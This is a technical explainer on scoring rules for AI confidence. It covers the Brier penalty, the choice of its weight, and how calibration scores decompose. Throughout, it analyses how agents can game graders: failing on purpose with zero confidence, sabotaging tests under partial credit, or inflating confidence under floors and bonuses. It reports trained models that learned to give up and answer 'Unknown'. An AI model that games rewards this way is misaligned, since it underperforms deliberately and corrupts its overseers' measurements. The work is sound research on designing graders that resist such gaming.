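Under the linear rule, a model with a 70% chance of being right does best by choosing level 4, for an expected 4 points. Under the combined reward, its best choice is level 3, for an expected 4.9 points, which is the closest to an honest report that the five-level scale allows. Tan and colleagues prove, under mild extra assumptions, that when a sound rule accepts only certain values, the best report is one of the two allowed values on either side of p, the model's chance of being right.

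The scores alone don't show which kind of rule RadLE uses. Claude Fable 5 led the models with 758 points, compared with 988.7 for a panel of radiologists, while Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy. Either rule could rank a less accurate but better calibrated model first. Readers need the full point table to tell whether the ranking is evidence of honest confidence.

Penalizing only wrong answers encourages an agent to report zero confidence, though it may seem a natural way to discourage overconfidence. With f(c) = 0 for a correct answer and g(c) = −c² for a wrong one, the expected reward is −(1 − p)c². For any p below 1, this is highest at c = 0, so even an agent with a 95% chance of success does best by reporting zero confidence. A fixed bonus for correct answers doesn't help, because it doesn't depend on the reported confidence. To make high confidence worth reporting, the formula must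 also penalize low confidence in a correct answer, as the (1 − c)² part of the Brier penalty does.

A penalty for confident errors doesn't necessarily reward honest reports. Suppose a wrong answer loses one point if its reported confidence was 0.8 or higher, and nothing otherwise. Under this rule alone, every report below 0.8 is equally good. If another part of the formula rewards high confidence, the agent can do best by reporting just below the threshold. For example, if a correct answer also earns points equal to its reported confidence, an agent should report 0.79 when its probability of success is up to about 0.82, and 1 when it is higher. The agent then reports only two values, which give almost no information about its probability of success.

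The reward for confidence might also come from outside the grader's formula, because people tend to rate confident-sounding replies more highly. Sahoo simulated this preference with a reward of up to 0.5 for words like "definitely" and "certainly", whether or not the answer was correct. With that reward, reporting maximum confidence is the best strategy whatever the probability p that the answer is correct.

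A sound penalty can also fail to reward honest confidence when the grader combines it with another term that depends on c. Suppose a grader multiplies the point for a correct answer by c, so that correct answers given with low confidence earn less, and then subtracts the Brier penalty. The agent then maximizes its expected reward by reporting 1.5p, capped at 1. The test therefore has to cover the agent's whole reward, including any bonuses the grader adds later.

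### Deriving the squared penalty from decisions

The squared penalty passes the test, but so do many other rules. One reason to prefer the squared penalty comes from how people use reported confidence. Many accept an answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t.

To discourage guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty based on one such threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is above t. A wrong answer loses one point at a threshold of 0.5, three at 0.75 and nine at 0.9.

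School and professional exams have long used fixed deductions of this kind. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tests open language models on the Spanish MIR, an exam that ranks doctors for specialist training. A wrong answer on the MIR loses a third of what a correct answer earns, so answering breaks even at a 1/4 probability of being right. A model's top choice among the four options always gets a probability of at least 1/4, so a model that followed its own stated probabilities would never leave a blank, even if they were badly inflated. Abstaining became possible under this rule only after the study replaced each model's confidence with its past success rate at similar confidence levels.

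A penalty with a single threshold only checks whether confidence falls on the correct side of it. At a threshold of 1/4, reports of 0.3 and 0.99 lead to the same decision and the same score. To check the whole scale, a grader needs many thresholds.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried varying the confidence threshold t while training a small model. For each problem, they drew t at random between 0 and 1, stated the resulting penalty for errors in the prompt, and used it to compute the reward. The model's refusal rate barely changed with t. Even at t = 0, where errors carried no penalty, it refused so many problems that it often scored below a model trained on correctness alone. They then asked the model to state its confidence as a number, applied every threshold to that number afterwards, and averaged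 the rewards.

The averaging can be done by hand. The first step is to multiply Kalai and colleagues' points by 1 − t, so that a correct answer gains 1 − t, a wrong answer loses t, and abstaining still gives 0. For any one threshold this changes only the units, so answering still has a positive expected score exactly when p is above t. But the thresholds are now easier to add together, because a correct answer scores one point more than a wrong one at every t.

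Now imagine one user for each threshold between 0 and 1. When the agent reports c, all the users with thresholds below c accept the answer and the others abstain. If the answer is correct, each accepting user gains 1 − t, and adding this up over all t from 0 to c gives c − c²/2. If the answer is wrong, each accepting user loses t, and the total is −c²/2. Doubling both totals gives

2c − c² if correct, and −c² if wrong.

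Since 2c − c² equals 1 − (1 − c)², both cases fit the formula y − (c − y)², which is the combined reward with λ = 1. Accuracy minus the Brier penalty therefore equals twice the average benefit to users who act on the agent's confidence. Wu and colleagues reach the same formula with a slightly different scale, on which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and abstaining earns 2t − 1.

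When the agent reports a confidence of 0.7, users with thresholds below 0.7 accept the answer. If it is correct, they gain 0.455 in total, which doubles to 0.91. If it is wrong, they lose 0.245, which doubles to 0.49. The combined reward gives the same values, 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 for a correct answer and −0.49 for a wrong one.

The derivation also explains the size of the penalty for exaggeration. Suppose the agent's success probability is 0.7 but it reports 0.9. The exaggeration doesn't affect users with thresholds below 0.7, who accept the answer regardless, or above 0.9, who reject it regardless. Users with a threshold t between 0.7 and 0.9 accept an answer they should have rejected, and each loses t − 0.7 on average. The total loss is 0.02, and doubling it gives 0.04, the (c − p)² that the Brier penalty adds for misreporting. A small exaggeration adds little because it changes few decisions,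 and the users affected were close to indifferent.

### What equal weighting assumes about users

Counting every threshold equally assumes that as many users have a threshold between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.8 and 0.9. It also assumes that, for every user, a correct answer is worth one point more than a wrong one. Both assumptions are reasonable for a public benchmark, whose results people will use in ways the grader can't foresee, but less so for an agent with one known job.

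Suppose a coding agent's patches go live without review if its confidence is high enough, and every team using it sets the cutoff between 0.9 and 1. Exaggerating from 0.3 to 0.5 adds a Brier penalty of 0.04, although no team changes its decision. Exaggerating from 0.85 to 0.95 adds only 0.01, although half the teams might release a patch that they should have held back. Moving all the score's weight to thresholds between 0.9 and 1, while keeping the total the same, would raise the penalty for going from 0.85 to 0.95 to 0.075. It would also remove the penalty for going from 0.3 to 0.5, so the agent would have no reason to distinguish those two values. Tan and colleagues show that a rule built from thresholds is strictly proper if every threshold gets some weight, so the grader should leave a little on the lower ones.

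Whether users are weighted equally also depends on which point scale the grader uses. Adding up Kalai and colleagues' original points instead of the rescaled ones gives more weight to users with high thresholds, because their losses are larger. A correct answer then earns c, and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). Tan and colleagues call this rule the Brier-log hybrid. Like the logarithmic rule, it has no limit on the penalty for a confident error.

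The next table gives the expected penalty for understating or overstating confidence by 0.2 when the success probability is 0.7. The rules use different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Overconfidence-4 is one of a family of rules that Tan and colleagues designed, and the number in its name controls how strongly the rule favors low thresholds. The weights in the first column assume a scale where a correct answer gains 1 − t and a wrong one loses t.

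| Thresholds with the most weight | Rule | Cost of reporting 0.5 | Cost of reporting 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | Brier, λ = 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Low | Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| High | Brier-log hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 |
| Low and high | Logarithmic | 0.082 | 0.154 |

Putting extra weight on high thresholds penalizes overstatement more than understatement, because an overstated report misleads users whose thresholds are just above p. Extra weight on low thresholds does the opposite. Wu and colleagues derive a clipped logarithmic rule by weighting both ends heavily, to emphasize users who want an answer at any risk and users who accept almost no risk. At p = 0.7 this rule penalizes overstatement more, but at p = 0.3 it penalizes understatement more, so reporting 0.1 is penalized more than reporting 0.5.

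All four rules still make 0.7 the best report, so an agent that knew its success probability exactly would report the same confidence under each. When the agent can't estimate p well, or training hasn't fully taught it to, the asymmetry affects which errors remain. Tan and colleagues trained models on rules from both sides of the Brier rule and found that their confidence tended to err in the direction the rule penalized less. A grader who knows that users suffer more from overstated confidence can therefore choose a rule like the hybrid and accept some understatement.

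## Setting the weight of the penalty beside the accuracy score

For any positive penalty weight λ, an agent maximizes its expected combined reward, y − λ(c − y)², by reporting its confidence honestly. A larger λ gives calibration more weight, but if λ is too large, an agent facing a difficult task can expect a higher reward from failing on purpose than from trying to answer correctly.

An honest agent with success probability p earns one point with probability p and has an expected Brier penalty of p(1 − p). Its expected reward is therefore

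p − λp(1 − p).

With λ = 1, the expected reward from an honest attempt is p², which rises from p = 0 to p = 1. With λ = 2, it can fall below zero. For example, an agent with p = 0.3 has an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12. If it instead submits an answer it knows is wrong and reports a confidence of 0, its forecast is exactly right, so it receives no penalty and earns 0.

This happens when the expected reward, p(1 − λ + λp), is negative, which is whenever p is below (λ − 1)/λ. For λ = 2, that means every task on which the agent has less than an even chance of success. It never happens when λ is 1 or less. Tan and colleagues call this behavior confidence reward hacking, and they include abstentions that the grader marks as wrong. This report uses the plainer term deliberate failure.

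The limit of λ = 1 also follows from comparing a wrong answer with a right one when the agent gives both a confidence of 0. The wrong answer earns 0. The right answer earns one point and loses λ, for a total of 1 − λ. When λ is above 1, this total is negative, so the right answer scores lower than the wrong one.

Tan and colleagues build this comparison into a general test. They call a reward safe (in their terms, "non-hackable") if it has three properties:

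- Higher confidence raises the reward for a correct answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
- The honest report has the highest expected reward.
- An honest agent's expected reward rises with its chance of success.

A reward provably has all three properties if it passes the slope test for honest reporting and gives a correct answer at least as many points as a wrong one when confidence is close to 0. Plain accuracy meets only a weaker version that allows ties. The proof relies on a property of any rule that rewards honest reports: the slope of the expected reward at p equals the gap between the rewards for a correct and a wrong answer at confidence p. For the combined reward, this gap is 1 − λ + 2λp, which is smallest at p = 0, so a grader needs to check only there.

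Damani and colleagues had already proved that the λ = 1 reward is safe, and that other scoring rules can be made safe if the gap they create between right and wrong answers is bounded. The logarithmic penalty puts no bound on this gap, so an agent with a low enough chance of success does better by failing, however small the penalty's weight.

### Converting percentages into λ

Graders often set weights as percentages. A score made of 40% accuracy and 60% Brier penalty is 0.4y − 0.6(c − y)², and dividing by 0.4 gives y − 1.5(c − y)². So λ is 1.5, and failing deliberately has a higher expected reward than trying on any task where p is below 1/3.

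| Accuracy | Brier penalty | λ | Deliberate failure pays when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.67 | never |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | never |
| 45% | 55% | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 70% | 2.33 | 0.57 |
| 20% | 80% | 4 | 0.75 |

Many graders report calibration as 1 minus the Brier score so that higher is better. This adds the same constant to every reward and doesn't change λ. Using Brier's original formula doubles λ, because with two outcomes it gives twice the value. A grader who gives equal weight to accuracy and the original formula has unintentionally set λ to 2.

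Only points that depend on correctness count toward the limit. Suppose a grader gives 30% to accuracy, 30% to code readability and 40% to the Brier penalty. If a wrong patch can be just as readable as a right one, λ is 40/30, or about 1.33, and an agent can expect a higher score from failing deliberately when p is below 0.25. A grader who subtracts a full penalty at each of ten steps but awards one point for the final result has a total penalty weight of 10.

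How heavily the penalty can be weighted without rewarding deliberate failure depends on the difference between the points for right and wrong answers, not on whether wrong answers score below zero. *CalibraRL* (2026) trains models that answer questions from retrieved documents, using a reward in which a wrong answer never scores more than −1, so lowering the confidence can't make its reward positive. But a model could still lose fewer points by failing on purpose than by trying. If a correct answer starts at 1 point and a wrong one at −1, the difference is two points, so the penalty can have a weight of up to 2 before deliberate failure can score better than trying.

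A large λ can also distort an evaluation even when no agent tries to exploit the rule. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving each task and reports a confidence of 0.4 each time. With λ = 2, its average reward is 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08. A program that submits empty files with a confidence of 0 scores higher, with an average reward of 0.

### Why a weight below 1 can be better

At λ = 1 the agent never gains by failing, but it gains very little by improving on hard tasks. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.10 increases the expected reward by 0.10² − 0.05² = 0.0075. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 increases it by 0.0925, about 12 times as much. Under plain accuracy, both improvements increase it by 0.05.

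| λ | Gain from raising p from 0.05 to 0.10 | Gain from raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 | Cost of claiming certainty when p is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.0394 | 0.0606 | 0.0225 |
| 0.5 | 0.0288 | 0.0713 | 0.0450 |
| 1 | 0.0075 | 0.0925 | 0.0900 |
| 1.5 | −0.0138 | 0.1138 | 0.1350 |
| 2 | −0.0350 | 0.1350 | 0.1800 |

This imbalance matters most when effort is limited. An agent dividing its time among several tasks will favor those it can almost certainly finish. In training, solving a hard problem slightly more often raises a model's average reward only slightly. Halving λ to 0.5 nearly quadruples the gain on the hard task. It also halves the expected reward lost by exaggerating, but honest reporting still earns the highest expected reward.

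λ = 1 is still useful for a public evaluation because the reward then measures the average benefit to users whose thresholds are evenly spread. In training, or wherever progress on hard tasks is the main goal, a value nearer 0.5 seems a better starting point.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, raises the related objection that the lowest Brier reward for a correct answer equals the highest for a wrong one, which might make learning sensitive to the mix of training data. At λ = 1, both rewards are 0 and occur when the agent reports a confidence of 0. The study's alternative gives every correct answer at least 1 point and every wrong one at most 0.

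A grader can get the same separation with the ordinary formula. If a correct answer earns 1 + λ points before the Brier penalty, its reward never drops below 1, and a wrong answer still earns at most 0. Dividing the rewards by 1 + λ gives the usual combined reward with a penalty weight of λ/(1 + λ), which is always below 1. For example, the separated reward with λ = 1 is equivalent to the usual reward with a weight of 0.5.

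The study also allows different weights for the confidence terms on right and wrong answers. If those terms are squared errors, an agent no longer scores best by reporting its true confidence when the weights differ. For example, if the error counts double on wrong answers, an agent with an even chance of success scores best by reporting 1/3. The asymmetric rules described earlier can deter overconfidence while keeping the honest report optimal.

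### Guessing, abstaining and paying for "I don't know"

At λ = 1, an honest guess never has a lower expected reward than an "I don't know" given with confidence 0 and marked wrong. With a smaller λ, the guess does better. A single guess can still lose points, but the loss is small when confidence is low. At λ = 1, a wrong answer with confidence 0.1 loses 0.01.

The combined reward also removes the advantage that refusing can have under the rule in *ConfidenceBench*. If the random answer that replaces a refusal counts toward accuracy, refusing earns 0.25 − 0.1875 = 0.0625 on average at λ = 1. An honest attempt at a four-option question earns at least as much, because the most likely option has a p of at least 0.25.

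Some graders want the agent to abstain when its chance of success, p, is below some threshold T. The simplest way is to keep λ at 1 and award T² points for an explicit abstention. If T = 0.5, abstaining earns 0.25 points. An agent with p = 0.4 then abstains, because its expected reward for an attempt is only 0.16, while an agent with p = 0.6 expects 0.36 and tries. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns nothing, so the agent has no reason to disguise an abstention as an answer. However, the grader gets no confidence estimates below T. *CalibraRL* also rewards abstentions separately, but it estimates the amount from how many of the model's other attempts at the same question were right and wrong.

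Tan and colleagues instead choose a threshold t and subtract two constants from a safe reward, one from the points for correct answers and another from the points for wrong ones, so that both rewards are zero at confidence t. They describe t as the confidence below which abstaining is better than attempting. They prove that, above t, the expected reward rises with p. But this doesn't mean that an agent just above t should attempt the task, because it could still do better by giving up entirely.

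Applied to the λ = 1 reward with t = 0.25, their method gives 0.5y − (c − y)² + 0.0625. Up to scale and a constant, this is the combined reward with λ = 2, so an agent does better by failing deliberately whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.4, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.0225, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets 0.0625. Under the Brier rule, trying therefore becomes worthwhile only above p = 2t. A grader who wants agents to abstain below 0.5 would have to set t to 0.25, and even then the reward wouldn't distinguish an honest "I don't know" from gibberish.

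Tan and colleagues leave open how a grader should treat a question that the agent lacks the information to answer. The agent could reply "not enough information" with full confidence, or guess with confidence close to 0. The first reply can earn a full point only if the grader accepts it as correct, so the answer key has to specify whether it is correct before the agent runs.

### Training models on safe and unsafe rewards

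Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn to fail on purpose. They used reinforcement learning to train three small open models (Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 4 billion, and Gemma 4 E2B). Each model wrote its reasoning, an answer and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100. During training, it made eight attempts at each question.

The BigMath and DeepMath-103K datasets contain mathematics problems. Each HotpotQA question comes with ten passages, two of them relevant. For HotpotQA-Modified, the researchers removed two passages from each question. Easy questions keep both relevant passages, medium ones lose one, and hard ones lose both, so the model has to answer the hard questions from what it learned in training.

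They trained Qwen 2.5 on all four datasets with 13 different rewards and then collected 16 answers to each test question. These are its accuracies for the rewards closest to the one discussed here:

| Dataset | Before reinforcement learning | Accuracy only | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | Brier penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 25.0% | 67.4% | 66.8% | 67.1% | 0.01% |
| DeepMath-103K | 16.3% | 42.4% | 40.6% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
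| HotpotQA | 43.6% | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 0.00% |
| HotpotQA-Modified | 27.9% | 42.0% | 41.7% | 28.6% | 0.00% |

With no points for correct answers, the model learned to get almost everything wrong and report almost no confidence. On BigMath this gave it a Brier score of 0.0002, which is nearly perfect. Training on the logarithmic penalty alone had the same effect.

With λ = 1, accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the model trained with the accuracy reward alone. With λ = 2, the results varied widely between datasets. The model stopped solving DeepMath problems altogether, including easy ones that it could learn to solve more than half the time with the accuracy reward alone. Late in training under rewards that allow deliberate failure, Qwen 2.5 sometimes gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

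On HotpotQA-Modified, the model gave up on only some of the questions:

| Questions | Accuracy only | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | Relative drop from accuracy only to λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 16% |
| Medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 45% |
| Hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 54% |

The model's relative loss was largest on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. Its largest drop in percentage points was on the medium questions (19.3 points, against 11.4 on the hard ones), where it had more correct answers to lose.

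A developer who looked only at the confidence figures would have preferred the λ = 2 model. Its Brier score on HotpotQA-Modified was 0.119, compared with 0.204 for the λ = 1 model. It gave a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 89% of the time, compared with 75% for the λ = 1 model. Deliberate failures improve both numbers because the model gives these wrong answers a confidence near 0.

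The exploit also earned more of the reward used in training. Scored with λ = 2, the model trained with λ = 2 averaged 0.049, while the model trained with λ = 1 averaged 0.009. Scored with λ = 1, the λ = 1 model did better, averaging 0.213 compared with 0.168 for the λ = 2 model.

On BigMath and ordinary HotpotQA, setting λ to 2 had little effect on accuracy. This is surprising for BigMath's hard problems, where the model reached 31.9% with λ = 2 and 32.3% with the accuracy reward. At success rates around 32%, an agent should usually earn more reward by failing on purpose. Starting accuracy doesn't explain why BigMath differed from HotpotQA-Modified, since BigMath started slightly lower. The formula can be used to predict which behavior earns more, but the model doesn't always learn that behavior in training. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when it does to future work. Little loss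 of accuracy on one dataset therefore doesn't show that λ = 2 is safe in general.

The larger Qwen 3 showed a weaker version of the same pattern on HotpotQA-Modified. Its accuracy on hard questions fell from 21.3% with the accuracy reward to 13.8% with λ = 2, but only from 66.6% to 64.9% on easy ones. On DeepMath-103K, the same model scored 45.3% with the accuracy reward and 69.1% with λ = 2. High rates of badly formatted replies affected accuracy in those runs, so the runs are weak evidence either way.

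### Logarithmic and asymmetric alternatives

If the reward is one point for a correct answer minus the ordinary logarithmic penalty, deliberate failure has a higher expected reward than trying to answer correctly whenever p is below about 0.65. This reward had worse effects on Qwen 2.5 than λ = 2 did, with accuracy falling to 9.5% on HotpotQA-Modified and to almost zero on DeepMath-103K.

Tan and colleagues made the logarithmic penalty safe by keeping confidence away from 0 and 1 and reducing the penalty's weight. They converted each whole-number report n to (n + 0.5)/101, so the lowest possible confidence was 1/202. They then multiplied the penalty by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. Under this rule, a correct answer at the lowest confidence scores exactly 0 and a wrong one scores slightly less, so an agent never gains by failing on purpose.

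With this version, Qwen 2.5 reached 43.3% on DeepMath-103K and 41.9% on HotpotQA-Modified, close to its results with the accuracy reward. But its Brier score on HotpotQA-Modified was 0.226, slightly worse than the 0.204 it reached with the simpler λ = 1 reward. A grader who needs heavy penalties for rare, confident failures could still choose this version.

The next table compares the asymmetric rules with the accuracy reward and the λ = 1 reward, ordered from most to least tolerant of overconfidence. All of them give 1 point for a correct answer with full confidence and 0 for a wrong answer with zero confidence.

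| Reward | Gain from raising p from 0.05 to 0.10 | Accuracy on DeepMath-103K | Average confidence minus accuracy on BigMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.050 | 42.4% | +0.32 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.036 | 42.0% | +0.18 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.013 | 42.9% | +0.04 |
| Brier, λ = 1 | 0.008 | 40.6% | +0.02 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.005 | 39.2% | −0.04 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.004 | 26.4% | +0.01 |

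The hybrid doesn't quite fit the trend toward less overconfidence, but its accuracy is more worrying. It passes every test for a reward that is safe from deliberate failure, yet the model trained on it solved far fewer DeepMath problems. This may be because the hybrid gives too little extra reward for progress on tasks the model usually fails, about half as much as the λ = 1 reward, and Qwen 2.5 started with its lowest accuracy on DeepMath. This explanation needs more testing, since the hybrid finished within about two points of the accuracy reward on the other three datasets.

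### Floors and bonuses

Replacing every reward below 0 with 0 avoids negative scores, but it also removes the penalty for wrong answers, because they never earn more than 0. A correct answer still earns 1 − (1 − c)² at λ = 1, so the agent does best by reporting a confidence of 1 on every task, even if its chance of success is 10%.

A lower floor only reduces the problem. Suppose no task can score below −0.5. An agent with p = 0.6 then has an expected reward of 0.36 if it reports honestly and 0.40 if it claims certainty. With this floor, claiming certainty has a higher expected reward than honest reporting for every p between 0.5 and 1.

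Rescaling avoids negative numbers without changing any incentive. With a penalty weight of λ, rewards run from −λ to 1, so the grader adds λ and divides by 1 + λ to put them between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, this means adding 1 and dividing by 2. Tan and colleagues prove that this kind of rescaling keeps a safe reward safe.

Bonuses for formatting are also harmless if right and wrong answers can earn them equally easily. In the Qwen 2.5 runs, a reply could earn up to 2.8 points for correct tags, a valid confidence and an answer of reasonable length, compared with one point for being right. The researchers also assigned the worst confidence whenever the model failed to report a valid one. At λ = 1, a correct answer without a valid confidence therefore earns 0 and a wrong one loses a point, so withholding the number never helps.

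A bonus for brevity is more dangerous because giving up is the quickest way to finish. Suppose an agent earns an extra 0.04 points by stopping immediately. Under plain accuracy, stopping scores higher than trying when p is below 0.04. Under the λ = 1 reward, it scores higher when p² is below 0.04, so when p is below 0.2. The penalty removes most of the reward for trying a hard task, so a small bonus can outweigh what is left. Lowering λ to 0.5 brings the cutoff down to about 0.07. Giving the bonus only for correct answers solves the problem, because an agent that gives up can't earn it.

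A limit on reply length can have a similar effect. If a long attempt might run out of space and lose a formatting bonus, the agent can secure the bonus by giving up early. A grader should therefore compare the total reward for an honest attempt with that for an immediate wrong answer, using a low p such as 0.05.

### Partial credit

Many agent tasks award partial credit s, a number from 0 to 1, such as the share of tests that a patch passes. Tan and colleagues consider only answers that are completely right or wrong, but the algebra extends easily. If the agent's expected credit is m, the expected value of (c − s)² is (c − m)² plus the variance of s, so the best report is c = m.

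With partial credit, the confidence number means something different. A report of 0.5 could come from an agent that is sure of passing half the tests or from one that has an even chance of passing all or none. If the reward is s − (c − s)², where s is the credit and c is the reported confidence, the first agent earns 0.5. The second has the same average credit but an expected reward of only 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so an agent maximizing its reward would prefer a certain credit of 0.3 to that gamble. This may suit a grader who values predictable work, but it discourages an agent from attempting a complete repair when a safe partial one is available.

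With partial credit, λ = 1 is also no longer low enough to rule out deliberate underperformance. Suppose a patch has a 10% chance of passing all ten tests and otherwise passes none. At λ = 1, its expected reward is the average credit minus the variance, or 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01. If the agent deliberately makes the patch fail five of the tests, it has a 10% chance of earning 0.5. The average credit falls to 0.05, but the variance falls to 0.0225, so the expected reward rises to 0.0275.

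To prevent this, extra credit must never reduce the reward, whatever confidence the agent has reported. The reward s − λ(c − s)² changes with s at a rate of 1 + 2λ(c − s). That rate is lowest, at 1 − 2λ, when the agent reports 0 and earns full credit, so λ can be at most 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the full patch in the example has an expected reward of 0.055 and the sabotaged one about 0.039.

Awarding partial credit for the work but asking only for the probability that every test passes can make the problem worse. Suppose a patch will certainly pass nine of the ten tests and has an even chance of passing the last. Its average credit is 0.95, and at λ = 1 an honest report of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.25, leaving 0.70. If the agent breaks the last test on purpose and reports 0, it scores 0.9. This happens because the penalty's weight is ten times the 0.1 points of credit for passing the last test.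 A grader who asks for the probability of a full pass should add at least λ points for achieving one.

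## Splitting the score into calibration and resolution

A high Brier score can have several causes. The agent's stated confidence may not match its success rate, the agent may be unable to tell its good work from its bad, or its tasks may simply have had uncertain outcomes. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula that separates these causes:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty term.

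The calibration term measures the gap between stated confidence and success rate. Resolution measures how much the success rate differs between tasks with high and low stated confidence. Resolution is subtracted, so more of it lowers the score. The uncertainty term depends only on the agent's overall success rate, a. Many published tables use the meteorologists' name for the calibration term, "reliability", which is confusing because a lower value is better.

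### Computing the three terms

The grader starts by grouping the tasks by stated confidence, so that all the tasks with a report of 0.7 form one group. For each group k, the grader records the group's share of all tasks (wₖ), its stated confidence (cₖ) and its success rate (aₖ). The terms are sums over the groups:

- calibration term = Σ wₖ(cₖ − aₖ)²
- resolution = Σ wₖ(aₖ − a)²
- uncertainty term = a(1 − a)

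Suppose agent C attempts 100 tasks and succeeds on 60. It states a confidence of 1.0 on 50 tasks and succeeds on 45 of them, a success rate of 0.9. It states a confidence of 0.5 on the other 50 and succeeds on 15, a rate of 0.3.

- Calibration term: 0.5 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.025
- Resolution: 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6)² + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.6)² = 0.09
- Uncertainty term: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

The Brier score is therefore 0.025 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.175. Scoring the tasks one by one gives the same result. The five failures at full confidence add 5 to the total penalty, and the 50 tasks at 0.5 confidence add 12.5. Dividing the total of 17.5 by the 100 tasks gives 0.175.

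*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions, gives the algebra behind the formula. Within group k, the average penalty is (cₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ), which is the earlier formula for the expected penalty with the group's success rate aₖ in place of p. Averaging (cₖ − aₖ)² over the groups gives the calibration term.

The remaining term, aₖ(1 − aₖ), is the variance of the outcomes within the group. The total variance, a(1 − a), is the uncertainty term. It equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of success rates between groups, which is the resolution. The average variance within groups is therefore the uncertainty minus the resolution. For agent C, that is 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15.

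*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that a grader can get the same terms by comparing Brier scores. Replacing each of agent C's reports with the success rate of its group changes 1.0 to 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.3. This lowers the Brier score from 0.175 to 0.15, and the difference of 0.025 is the calibration term. Replacing every report with the overall success rate of 0.6 gives a Brier score of 0.24, which is the uncertainty term. Subtracting 0.15 from 0.24 gives the resolution term, 0.09.

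### Four agents compared

Agents A and B have the same overall success rate as C. Agent A reports 0.6 every time, and agent B makes the corrected reports, 0.9 and 0.3. Agent D succeeds on 95 tasks and always reports 1.0. The last column gives the combined reward with λ = 1.

| Agent | Reports (successes) | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty term | Brier score | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
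| A | 0.6 on 100 tasks (60) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.9 on 50 (45), 0.3 on 50 (15) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| C | 1.0 on 50 (45), 0.5 on 50 (15) | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.175 | 0.425 |
| D | 1.0 on 100 (95) | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated and agent C is overconfident in both of its groups, yet C has the better Brier score. C's reports are also more useful. If the tasks are software repairs and a reviewer has time to inspect 50 of them, checking the ones that C marked 0.5 would catch 35 of its 40 failures. With A's reports, the reviewer would have to choose at random and would catch about 20. A Brier penalty therefore rewards separating good work from bad as well as calibration. Here, C's resolution improves its score by 0.09, while its miscalibration worsens it by only 0.025.

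Agent D has the best Brier score of the four, even though it has no resolution and is slightly overconfident. Its score is low because it rarely fails, which makes its uncertainty term only 0.0475. An agent produces the outcomes it forecasts, so a more accurate agent can get a lower Brier score without being any better at predicting its own mistakes. This problem hardly arises in weather forecasting, where rival forecasters predict the same rain and so share one uncertainty term.

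The combined reward makes this effect explicit. Subtracting the three terms from accuracy with λ = 1 gives

a − Brier score = a² + resolution − calibration term.

Agent D earns 0.9025 from its accuracy and loses 0.0025 for overconfidence. Agent B earns 0.36 from accuracy and 0.09 from resolution. An agent with a 60% success rate can earn at most 0.24 from resolution, for a total of 0.60, so under this reward better forecasting can't make up for D's lead in accuracy.

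### The skill score

To remove most of the effect of accuracy, a grader can compare the agent's Brier score with the score it would have had by reporting its overall success rate every time. The skill score is

1 − Brier score/(a(1 − a)).

The Brier skill score equals 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts that score the same as the constant report, and less than 0 for worse ones. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) relates it to Murphy's terms by dividing each by the uncertainty term, a(1 − a). The skill score is then (resolution − calibration term)/(a(1 − a)), so it is positive only when an agent's resolution exceeds its calibration term.

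Agent A's skill score is 0, B's is 0.375, C's is 0.27 and D's is −0.05. Agent D has the best Brier score, 0.05, but the worst skill score, because constantly reporting 0.95 would have given it a Brier score of 0.0475.

The skill score becomes unstable when a is near 0 or 1, because the denominator is then tiny. Suppose an agent succeeds on 99 of 100 tasks and reports 1.0 on every success. Its confidence on the one failure can then change its skill score drastically, from −0.01 if it reports 1.0 to 0.75 if it reports 0.5. With 100 successes, the denominator is zero and the skill score is undefined. For very strong or very weak agents, reporting the Brier score, the number of failures and the confidence stated on each failure is safer.

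The skill score is also a bad reward, because the agent can change the denominator. If agent D deliberately fails 45 of the tasks it would have solved and reports 0 on them, its Brier score stays at 0.05, but its success rate drops to 50% and its skill score rises from −0.05 to 0.80. Even without deliberate failure, the honest report isn't always exactly the best one, because the denominator depends on the success rate on the same tasks. This effect disappears as the number of tasks grows.

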